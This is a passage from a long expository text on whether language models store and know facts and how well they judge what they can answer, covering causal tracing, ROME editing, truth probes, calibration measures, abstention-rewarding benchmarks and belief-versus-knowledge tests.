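Even a correct citation doesn't show that the answer came from the page, because the model may already have stored "Paris". Researchers could test this by giving the system an altered page that names Lyon as the capital. If the system answers "Lyon", it has followed the page but accepted a false claim, whereas if it answers "Paris", it has rejected the claim but ignored the page. A well-informed person would dismiss the claim if it appeared on one anonymous website, but would change her mind if every major newspaper reported that the French government had moved to Lyon. A better test would vary how trustworthy the pages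 are and give the system credit for changing its answer only when the evidence supports the change.

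## Looking for facts inside a language model

Varying the prompt can give stronger evidence that a model has stored a fact, but it still judges the model by its output. A model can output "Paris" through word association alone, and it can output "Sydney" even when its hidden states contain information that points to Canberra. Examiners face a similar problem with a suspect who denies recognising a bracelet, so they measure his skin's response. Researchers can examine a model much more thoroughly, because they can record every number it computes, change some of them and run it again. This requires access to the model's weights, so most of the studies use small models with published weights.

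### Tracing where an answer comes from

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues tried to find where GPT-2 XL stores facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The model dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. It has one hidden state for each token at each layer. Within each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's state separately.

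Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same prompt, "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. **Clean run.** The model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its hidden states.
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the numbers that stand for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less probable.
3. **Restored run.** They add the noise again but put back one of the saved hidden states, and see how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

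The recovery is the indirect effect of that one state:

indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise).

The researchers repeated this for every token and layer, and averaged the results over 1,000 facts. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single state could recover 8.7 of them. Some of the influential states were in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce the answer there. The others were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. At that token, restoring an MLP's output recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention's output recovered only 1.6.

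Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers look up stored facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. The pattern behind this inference has also appeared in other models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites in four models, including some that fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the tracing results on Google's Gemma-2-2B.

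### Rewriting a fact

If an MLP stores the fact, changing its weights should change the answer. Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one table of weights in the MLP, W, as a lookup table. Multiplying W by a list of numbers that stands for a subject (the key, k) gives another list that stands for what the model has stored about it (the value). To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME

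1. finds the key by averaging the numbers that reach W when the model reads "Space Needle" after various short random texts;
2. searches for a new value, v, that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing its continuation of "Space Needle is a" as little as possible; and
3. replaces W with

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v, so the new table returns the new value for the Space Needle. C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia, and including it keeps the change to other subjects small.

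On a standard set of 10,000 facts, models edited this way gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. According to Budding, the edits also mostly carried over to reworded prompts and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. In one of her examples, researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, and the model then wrote that people pass the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower.

A successful edit does not show where the model had stored the original fact, so the researchers may not have found and replaced it. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places causal tracing identified. Similarly, someone can change what a radio audience hears by tampering with the microphone or the transmitter, without knowing where the script is.

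Examples in *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) add to the doubt. When the researchers traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL, the method pointed to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. They also converted the hidden states at each layer into word predictions to see where an answer emerged. For Elon Musk's birthplace, the first sign of South Africa among the top ten predictions came at layer 39. After a ROME edit changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top prediction at layer 24. The edit seems to have imposed an answer early instead of updating whatever produced the old one. These are a few hand-picked cases, but they fit Hase's result. A single edit can also do wider damage. After an edit that placed China in Antarctica, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold.

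The Brandenburg Gate example suggests that an edit can carry over to a fact's consequences, but it is exceptional. Zhong and colleagues' edited models did badly on questions that combined a new fact with others. Editing therefore changes a model's answers to rewordings of a fact more reliably than its answers about what follows from the fact.

### Training a probe for truth

Causal tracing starts from one fact and looks for the states that produce it. A probe looks for something more general, a feature of the hidden states that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones on any subject. The recipe in *LUMOS* (2026) is typical:

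1. Pair each question with one right answer and one wrong one.
2. Give the model the question and an answer, and record the hidden state of the last token at every layer.
3. For each layer, fit a formula that turns the hidden state *h* into a probability that the answer is right.
4. Choose the layer whose probe has the highest AUROC on a separate set of questions.
5. Test that probe on questions it has not met.

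The formula is usually a logistic regression,

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w·h multiplies each number in the hidden state by a fitted weight and adds up the results, and *b* is a constant. Testing on new questions is essential, because a probe trained on "Canberra" could simply have learned the capital of Australia from the researchers. On new questions it can succeed only if right answers have something in common inside the model.

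A probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting something other than truth. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes on statements and then tested them on the negations of those statements. The probes did worse than chance, as Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Suppose the training set marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Lyon is the capital of France" as false. A probe could get both right by responding to whether the two names usually occur together. It would then get both negations wrong, calling "Paris is not the capital of France" true and "Lyon is not the capital of France" false, which would explain the worse-than-chance results.

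Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured how much a probe can depend on such clues. They gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, lists of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. A probe separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.962. With the premises removed, nothing could show whether the conclusion followed, but the AUROC was still 0.817, so much of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded by itself. When the invalid conclusions contained the same words as the valid ones with the roles swapped, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, so most of the signal in those cases depended on the premises.

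Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2024 that an internal state must meet four conditions to count as something like a belief:

- **Accuracy:** it tracks the truth.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic, so that a statement and its negation do not both come out true.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its output.

They thought existing methods did not meet this standard. The results on negation violate coherence, a problem that better training data might fix. But even a perfectly accurate probe would not show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

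### Answers a model ranks first but never gives

Probes also provide evidence that models contain facts they do not output. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measure a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers. For each question, they calculate the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher, a measure very close to AUROC. The scores can come from the model's outputs or from its hidden states. If a score based on hidden states ranks answers better than every score based on outputs, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

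They tried three output scores, which were the probability that the model produces the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a probe. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they had the model generate 1,000 answers, used another language model to grade them, and added the right answer if it had not appeared.

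One question asked who makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. These are some of the scores for Gemma-2-9B:

| Answer | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
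| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

The probe ranked answers better than any output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average advantage over the best output score was 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Asking the model to judge an answer always gave a better ranking than the probability of producing it, so a model can still recognise some answers that it fails to produce.

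Gekhman and colleagues count a perfect ranking as full knowledge, which is generous. In the Volvo example, the probe gives "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right and scores "Volvo" only slightly higher than "BMW Group".

On 9% of all the questions, the right answer did not appear once in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. The researchers compare this to the tip-of-the-tongue state. Choosing the generated answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the options.

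In those cases, though, the researchers supplied the right answer, so the result resembles success on Hart's recognition test rather than recall. The right answer also came from a database, whereas the wrong ones came from the model, so a probe might respond partly to a difference in style. Researchers could check this by adding wrong names from the same database.

The comparison may also favour the probe because it was trained on about 2,000 other questions, while the output scores had no training. Villuri and colleagues show that a small adjustment to the outputs can make a large difference. Their smallest model answered "yes" to all 1,200 logic questions, half of them wrongly, although a probe reached an AUROC of 0.964. The model always said "yes" because it scored "yes" above "no" on every question. Yet the gap between the two scores was usually wider for valid conclusions, and gave an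 AUROC of 0.887. Changing the gap required for a "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a related model with 8 billion weights, the probe's advantage over the output scores was only 0.008.

This doesn't explain away the Volvo result, because Gekhman and colleagues compare rankings, which stay the same when the cut-off moves, and because recalling an obscure manufacturer is a different task from checking a deduction. But it does mean that a wrong answer and an accurate probe are not enough to show that information is missing from the output. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. Short names offer fewer such clues than whole sentences, but they may still offer some.

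### Tacit knowledge

Budding draws on the editing experiments to argue that models can have tacit knowledge, in a sense the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. It lies between two other ways in which a system can be said to know something. A program with *explicit* knowledge has an entry in a database stating that Paris is the capital of France, and looks it up. A program that merely *conforms* to the fact gives the right outputs, whatever produces them. A program with *tacit* knowledge has no entry that anyone could read off, but an internal structure that plays the same role in causing its answers. Davies sets three conditions:

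- **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs have meanings.
- **Causal systematicity.** Where several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a single internal mechanism (a "causal common factor") produces them all.
- **Syntactic structure.** Inputs with related meanings share an internal property that brings that mechanism into play.

A language model could complete both "The capital of France is" and "The French seat of government is the city of" with "Paris" by using one mechanism, or by memorising each sentence and using two unconnected processes. The outputs would look the same, but an intervention can distinguish the two cases. If one mechanism produces both answers, altering it so that the first becomes "Berlin" should also change the second, without changing the model's answer for the capital of Spain. If the model memorised the sentences separately, only the first answer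 would change. Budding argues that ROME edits largely had the effects expected of a common mechanism, since they carried over to rewordings and left most other facts unchanged, though she calls the evidence preliminary.

Davies himself denied that neural networks of this kind could meet the third condition. They represent the word "coffee" by slightly different numbers in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two representations share no identical property that could activate the same mechanism. Budding replies that similarity is enough, because language models give inputs with related meanings similar representations, which can lead to the same processing. Her reply seems reasonable, but it makes the condition a matter of degree, and part of her evidence for shared processing comes from the edits.

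The edits are weaker evidence than they appear. Budding accepts that some fail to generalise, that others disturb unrelated facts, that Hase's results cast doubt on the common factor's location, and that this factor may be spread over several layers. An edit may also *create* the common factor. Every rewording of the Eiffel Tower prompt mentions the tower, so the model processes its name each time. Writing "Rome" into that step could change all the answers at once, even if separate processes had produced "Paris" before. Benz and colleagues' example of Musk's birthplace fits this suspicion. A better test would disable the suspected mechanism without inserting a new answer, and see whether the model then fails on all the rewordings together.

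Davies's conditions also do not mention truth. After a perfect edit, a model would meet them for the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, just as it had for the claim that it is in Paris. One could add truth as a fourth condition, but knowledge in the ordinary sense may also need belief, and perhaps a grasp of what a capital is. Budding notes these doubts about the word "knowledge" but sets them aside, because she mainly wants to know what explains a model's behaviour.

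### Information that only an outsider can read

A tree's rings carry information about its age, but nobody thinks the tree knows how old it is. Millière and Buckner say that most theories of representation require an internal state to carry information about something and the system to use that information to guide what it does. The rings meet only the first requirement, which is also the only one a probe tests. To test the second, researchers have to change the state and see whether the output changes to match.

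They describe a model trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the positions of the pieces from its hidden states. When researchers altered the states so that the probe read a different piece on one square, the model's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board, so the model was evidently using the information. Gekhman and colleagues' rankings do not test whether a model uses what a probe reads about facts. One test would be to alter what the probe reads when the model judges "BMW" as the maker of the bus, and see whether the model's judgement changes from "True" to "False".

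Knowing whether a model uses the information a probe reads would also help to explain the model's errors. If a model answers "Sydney" because an internal state carries the wrong information, correcting that state should correct the answer. If the answer doesn't change, the mistake came mostly from something other than what the probe read.

The unconfident examinee has no sense of knowing the date, but her stored information still influences what she writes. An answer that never appears in 1,000 attempts has no comparable effect. A defender of hidden knowledge could borrow Rose and Schaffer's idea of masking and say that something in how the model generates text blocks a fact it has stored. That would be more convincing if an ordinary change of circumstances brought the answer out, as calming down does for Kate. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It counts a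 fact as *encoded* if a model can reproduce it in a context like the training text, but as *known* only if the model can also answer questions about it in different wordings and in both directions.

Cryptographers are more permissive, since they say a prover knows a secret if an outside program can extract it. But that program has to produce the secret, whereas a probe only scores names that someone gives it.

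It is more reasonable to credit the model that always said "yes" with the information in its hidden states. When Villuri and colleagues put four worked examples in its prompt, its accuracy rose to about 82%, mainly because the examples moved the cut-off. The model could then use the information without an outside classifier. A developer could also build a probe into a chatbot and use the probe to choose among the answers the model generates. The information would then guide what the chatbot tells its users, but the whole system would be using it, rather than the model alone, as when an assistant looks up a capital in an encyclopedia.

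## How well language models judge what they can answer

Reading a model's hidden states requires access to its weights, which most chatbot users don't have. They need some sign from the model itself of which answers are likely to be right. Researchers use four signals for this, and they can give different results for the same question.

### Four signals of confidence

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia.

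- **Probability of the answer.** The program multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that make up "Canberra". If the model splits the word into two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.99, the answer scores 0.89.
- **Agreement across samples.** The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness. If six answers out of ten are "Canberra" and four are "Sydney", agreement is 0.6. A related measure, semantic entropy, groups answers by meaning and calculates how spread out they are. Here it is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67, where zero means that all the answers agree.
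- **A yes/no judgement before answering.** The prompt asks whether the model can answer the question, and the program compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no".
- **Confidence in words.** The model writes that it is, say, 80% sure.

The yes/no judgement is the closest to what psychologists call the feeling of knowing, because it concerns a question the model hasn't answered yet, while the others usually concern a particular answer. The probability of an answer has a special weakness, because a model can divide it between different wordings of the same answer. For example, "Canberra" may get a low probability only because "The capital is Canberra" was also likely.

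### Early results

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models of up to 52 billion weights from the AI company Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. These models are weak by current standards, but many later studies use the same methods.

The researchers began with multiple-choice questions, which the model answers by picking a letter, so different wordings of the same answer don't matter. The largest model was well calibrated, and larger models were generally better calibrated than smaller ones. But replacing one of the options with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, and the largest model chose that option too rarely. A model can apparently rank several options well without recognising when all of them are wrong.

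Next, the models proposed their own answers and then judged whether each one was true. Without worked examples in the prompt, they gave most answers a probability near 50%. With examples, they were reasonably well calibrated, and the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them improved its judgments further, especially when the answers were short.

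The researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. They had a model answer each trivia question 30 times, then trained it to predict the share of answers that were right. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864. This ability carried over only partly to other kinds of question. The same predictor had an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic, but 0.606 when the task was to supply the last word of a story passage, where it gave low scores to almost everything. Training on that task as well raised the figure to 0.853.

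A high share of right answers doesn't always show knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random from that range would be right about three-quarters of the time.

Most of these models had no assistant training. The researchers briefly tested some that had it and found their calibration very poor, but a single adjustment that spread the probabilities more evenly largely corrected the problem on three sets of questions. Assistant training had apparently made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them.

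### What recent assistants claim to know

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked several recent assistants trivia questions. They asked for the answer in one conversation and whether the model knew it in a separate one. The separation matters because a model that has just given an answer may claim to know it merely to be consistent.

Their percentages imply the following results, including a likelihood ratio for each model's claims to know.

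| Model | Right answers | Claims to know, when right | Claims to know, when wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 1.6 |

A "yes" from any of these models is very weak evidence that it will answer correctly. A "no" is more informative, raising the odds of a wrong answer about fivefold for GPT-5.2, fourfold for Gemini and threefold for Claude. But the models answer most questions correctly, so Claude was right 82% of the time even after saying "no".

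Simple agreement between the claims and the results would give a misleading picture. Gemini's claims matched its results on 91% of the questions, the highest figure of the three, but it would have reached 93% by always saying "yes". Park and colleagues therefore use a measure called d′:

d′ = z(share of "yes" when right) − z(share of "yes" when wrong),

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Always saying "yes" earns no credit on this measure. Zero means that the claims don't separate right answers from wrong ones, and the researchers regard about 1 as moderate. Claude scored 0.95, GPT-5.2 scored 0.94 and Gemini scored 0.68.

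Small models with published weights did much worse, but training helped them. The researchers made many slightly altered copies of a model and moved its weights towards the copies that scored best. A copy got one point for a right answer and another for correctly judging whether it could answer. Without points for right answers, a copy could have scored perfectly by answering every question wrongly and judging that it could answer none. Training raised the d′ of one model with 3 billion weights from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above all three commercial assistants, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

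Confidence stated as a number can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models to rate from 0 to 1 their chance of getting each of 100 reasoning problems right, before and after attempting it. Gemini 3 Flash had an AUROC of 0.82 before and 0.74 after, but its ratings differed from its actual accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an average gap of 13 points before and 11 after, was the only model to meet the researchers' standards for both discrimination and calibration.

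### Tests that reward "I don't know"

Ordinary tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, and the model gains nothing by leaving a question blank, even when it can tell that it doesn't know the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who train models to do well on such tests are teaching them to guess.

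Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *c* points and a blank costs nothing. A model with probability *p* of being right expects *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* points from answering, so it should answer only if

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

The confidence threshold for answering is 50% when a wrong answer loses one point and 75% when it loses three. Test designers can state the penalty in advance so that a model can apply the right threshold.

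OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis published in November 2025, uses this kind of score on 6,000 questions. A model gains a point for each right answer, loses one for each wrong answer and gets nothing for declining, and the total is converted to a scale from −100 to 100. A model that declined every question would score zero. When the test appeared, only three models scored higher than that, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8.

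Such a score still mixes knowledge with judgement. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 because it answered just over half of the questions correctly, even though it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 88% of the rest. Someone who wants to know whether a model can tell what it knows should therefore look at its wrong answers and refusals separately.

### Names that switch off a refusal

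In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features are patterns of internal activity that respond to particular kinds of content. Some are active by default when a user asks a question, and push the model towards replying that it can't answer. Other features suppress these when the model recognises a name, which suggests one way that models come to answer when they shouldn't.

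The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When they artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

The model can recognise a name but lack the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that recognising Karpathy's name suppressed the model's refusal, so it had to produce some title.

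In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues found similar signals in Google's Gemma models. By strengthening or weakening these signals, they could make a model refuse questions about well-known people or films, or invent facts about unknown ones. They first found the signals in models without assistant training, but the same signals also affected refusals in the assistant versions. Assistant training seems to have linked refusal to signals of familiarity that the models already had.

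This resembles the effect of a familiar name on people, as when students who couldn't say which state Yale is in still felt they might recognise it. But familiarity leads people to search their memory, and they can still leave a blank if they find nothing. In the Karpathy example, the familiar name stops the model from refusing, so it answers whether or not it has the information. The comparison also rests on a few models and mostly on questions about names.

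### A functional feeling of knowing

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, borrow the psychologists' term for the yes/no judgement. They call it *functional*, and state that they use it "without implying subjective experience". Their score for a question *q* is

J(q) = P(yes | q) / (P(yes | q) + P(no | q)).

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Dividing by the sum leaves out the probability of every other reply. The researchers call it an *illusion* when the model judges that it can answer but gets the question wrong, and an *omission* when it judges that it can't but would have been right.

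The researchers tested what influences the score by putting short texts in front of 1,460 trivia questions, leaving out any text that contained the answer. They used Qwen2.5-7B after training its judgement.

| Text before the question | Mean score | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 41% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 48% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.30 | 44% |
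| Correct related sentences | 0.68 | 51% |
| False related sentences | 0.77 | 40% |

False sentences about the subject raised the score more than correct ones did, even though they slightly lowered accuracy. Priming had a similar effect in people. Unrelated text had the largest effect, lowering the score sharply without making the answers worse. This looks more like sensitivity to an odd prompt than like anything in the human studies.

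Fu and colleagues also looked at 1,149 questions that the model got wrong 16 times out of 16. The average score was 0.41 when its wrong answers were scattered and 0.81 when it nearly always gave the same wrong answer. This fits Koriat's account, in which people judge by what comes to mind, whether or not it is right. It also means that agreement across samples and the yes/no judgement can fail on the same questions, so one is not an independent check on the other. But the overall correlation was weak, at 0.24. The researchers didn't run these tests on the model before its judgement training, so they can't say whether the training produced this sensitivity.

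To find where the judgement arises, they used causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues had applied to facts, and measured how much the yes/no judgement recovered. In models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, recovery peaked about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, the peak was at layer 20 or 21 for all six versions of the judgement prompt. Meng and colleagues had found the strongest signs of stored facts earlier, in the middle layers.

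Fu and colleagues conclude that the judgement is separate from recalling the fact. But the late signal appeared mainly at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to produce "yes" or "no". Meng and colleagues also found influential late states at the end of the prompt when a model was about to name a city. The late signal may therefore partly show where a model prepares any reply. Fu and colleagues caution that the signal's location depends on the prompt and the method.

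### When a model learns new facts

If a model's judgement of what it can answer reflects what it knows, that judgement should change when the model learns something. Fu and colleagues trained seven models on new facts, and separately tried training the judgement afterwards. All changes below are measured against the original model.

| Model | Original accuracy | Change after new facts | Original AUROC | Change after new facts | Change after training both |
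|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | +2 points | 0.519 | −0.016 | +0.211 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | +6 | 0.529 | −0.035 | +0.248 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | +12 | 0.739 | −0.220 | +0.051 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | +7 | 0.724 | −0.042 | +0.100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | +6 | 0.762 | +0.004 | +0.068 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | +4 | 0.819 | −0.026 | +0.020 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | +2 | 0.672 | −0.038 | +0.063 |

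Accuracy rose in all seven models, but AUROC fell in six. Most of the falls were small, and only the 3-billion-weight model's was dramatic. Some models more often denied that they could answer questions they got right, while others more often claimed that they could answer questions they got wrong. Training the judgement as well made every model better at judging itself than it was originally, and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

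In the researchers' main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B learned the answers to 5,000 trivia questions by ordinary training, and its AUROC on 1,000 other questions fell from 0.688 to 0.519, close to chance. The other signals were barely better:

| Signal after the training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.541 |
| Agreement, comparing meanings | 0.567 |
| Yes/no judgement | 0.519 |
| Confidence in words, on a ten-step scale | 0.529 |

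This training was unusually damaging, as it also lowered accuracy on the other questions from 67% to 55%. Fu and colleagues therefore tried a gentler method, in which the model wrote its own answers and the training corrected only the wrong words. Accuracy on the other questions held steady, but AUROC still fell, to 0.603, so forgetting does not fully explain why the model's judgement got worse.

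They fix this by saving several versions of the model while it learns and training the judgement on all of them. The same question then has the label "no" for an early version and "yes" for a later one, so the model can't simply memorise which questions are answerable. This raised AUROC to 0.770. A last stage rewards the model for answering correctly when it can and for explaining what it lacks when it can't, with larger penalties for wrong answers. AUROC then reached 0.809.

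Judgement training has to be repeated as a model learns more. After two more rounds of new facts, the score for a judgement trained only in the first round had fallen from 0.798 to 0.754, while the score for one retrained each round stayed near 0.80. An existing method already reached 0.810 on the original model, so the new training mainly helps models whose knowledge has changed. It didn't work for two older Llama-2 models, which learned new facts but whose judgements stayed at chance.

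### Reasoning before judging

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Fu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B solve 440 mathematics problems, then showed it increasing amounts of its own reasoning and asked whether it could solve each problem. The AUROC of its judgments was 0.60 when it saw only the question, 0.67 with half the reasoning, 0.74 with three-quarters and 0.91 with all of it.

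By the end, though, the model can inspect a finished solution instead of having to predict from the question alone whether it will succeed. The biggest improvement came in the last quarter of the reasoning, where a solution usually reaches its answer. A person can also judge an answer better after working through the problem, but that doesn't show that their feeling of knowing has become more accurate.

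Long reasoning can also make a model surer of a mistake. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, cite research on reasoning models that state falsehoods with high confidence and reinforce these errors when they try to reflect. In a small experiment by Cao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 retried 100 problems. It got 40% right when it could see all its earlier reasoning, and 47% when it saw only its earlier answers and its doubts about them. The difference is within the margin of error, but it is what one would expect if the model was repeating its first mistakes.

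### Judging well without acting on it

Psychologists distinguish monitoring, which is judging one's own thinking, from control, which is using that judgement to decide what to do. A student who feels unsure of an answer, for example, might check it. Cao and colleagues found that the ratings given by the nine models they tested were related to whether the models got a problem right, but that the models did not consistently reason for more or less time on problems they rated lower.

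That is not necessarily a fault. An exam candidate may sensibly skip a question she expects to fail, and further thought about a problem she has already solved is wasted. A better test is whether using the ratings would improve the results.

The researchers built an outside program to decide whether to accept an answer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 or have the model try again. The model rated its chances once before starting a problem and rated its answer after each attempt. The program applied a decision rule to both ratings, which the researchers had fitted on 100 separate problems. If there were several attempts, the model then chose between them without seeing its ratings.

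Over 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per problem. Making four independent attempts at every problem and choosing among them reached only 53.7% and cost nearly twice as much. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on the problems where the model was least confident after its first attempt, but fell from 67% to 64% on those where it was most confident.

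These results suggest that the ratings contain useful information the model was not using. They don't show how much of the gain came from the ratings, because later attempts also benefited from earlier answers. In a test on 100 problems, the full system scored 47.0%, and retrying at random the same number of times scored 45.7%, a difference far too small to show how much the ratings contributed.

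The model's ratings also varied over five times as much between problems as between attempts at the same problem, so they often showed that a problem was hard but not which of the model's solutions was right.

### Comparisons with people

Koriat's students had a gamma of 0.49 between their ratings and their choices on the recognition test, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75 if there are no ties. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same AUROC for the ratings it gave after solving reasoning problems. The match means little by itself, because Koriat deliberately included misleading questions and recognising a name is very different from solving a problem. But it shows that recent models are not obviously worse than people at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

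Language models may be worse than people at learning from experience. Trent Cash and colleagues (2025) had people and chatbots predict how many of 20 hand-drawn sketches they would identify, then estimate afterwards how many they had identified. People's estimates were more accurate than their predictions. One Gemini model identified fewer than one sketch on average, yet afterwards estimated that it had identified about 14. That model is now old, and a system that isn't told which answers were right has little to learn from. According to Liu and colleagues, Mark Steyvers and Megan Peters also see differences between people and models in how much feedback and training improve self-assessment, and in whether the skill carries over from one subject to another.

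### "I know" and "I believe"

An assistant also has to interpret other people's claims to know or believe things. If Carl writes that he believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks whether he believes it, the right answer is yes. But if he writes that he *knows* it and asks whether he does, the right answer is no.

In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models on questions of this kind. They found that the models lacked a firm grasp of the rule that only truths can be known, and often failed to acknowledge a user's false belief. The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. When users stated a belief, GPT-4o correctly confirmed that they held it 98.2% of the time if the belief was true and 64.4% if it was false. For DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, the rate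 fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

The models tended to correct the fact instead of answering the question about the belief. In effect, they treated "believe" like "know", as if a person could only believe something true. However, a user who states a false belief and then asks about it may well want a correction, so some of these errors could come from a reasonable guess about what the user wants. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) examines this by varying the verb among 18 alternatives and telling models that they must, may or must not check the facts. It finds that performance depends on the phrasing.

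Newer models do better on related tests. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 had to predict where someone with a false belief would look for an object. It almost always chose the place where the person believed the object was, whereas human participants' estimates shifted 11 percentage points towards the true location because they knew it. On a harder test that requires consistent answers to several questions about who knows what, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports a score of 67.4 for GPT-5.5 and 87.5 for people. The best model in 2023, GPT-4, scored 12.3.

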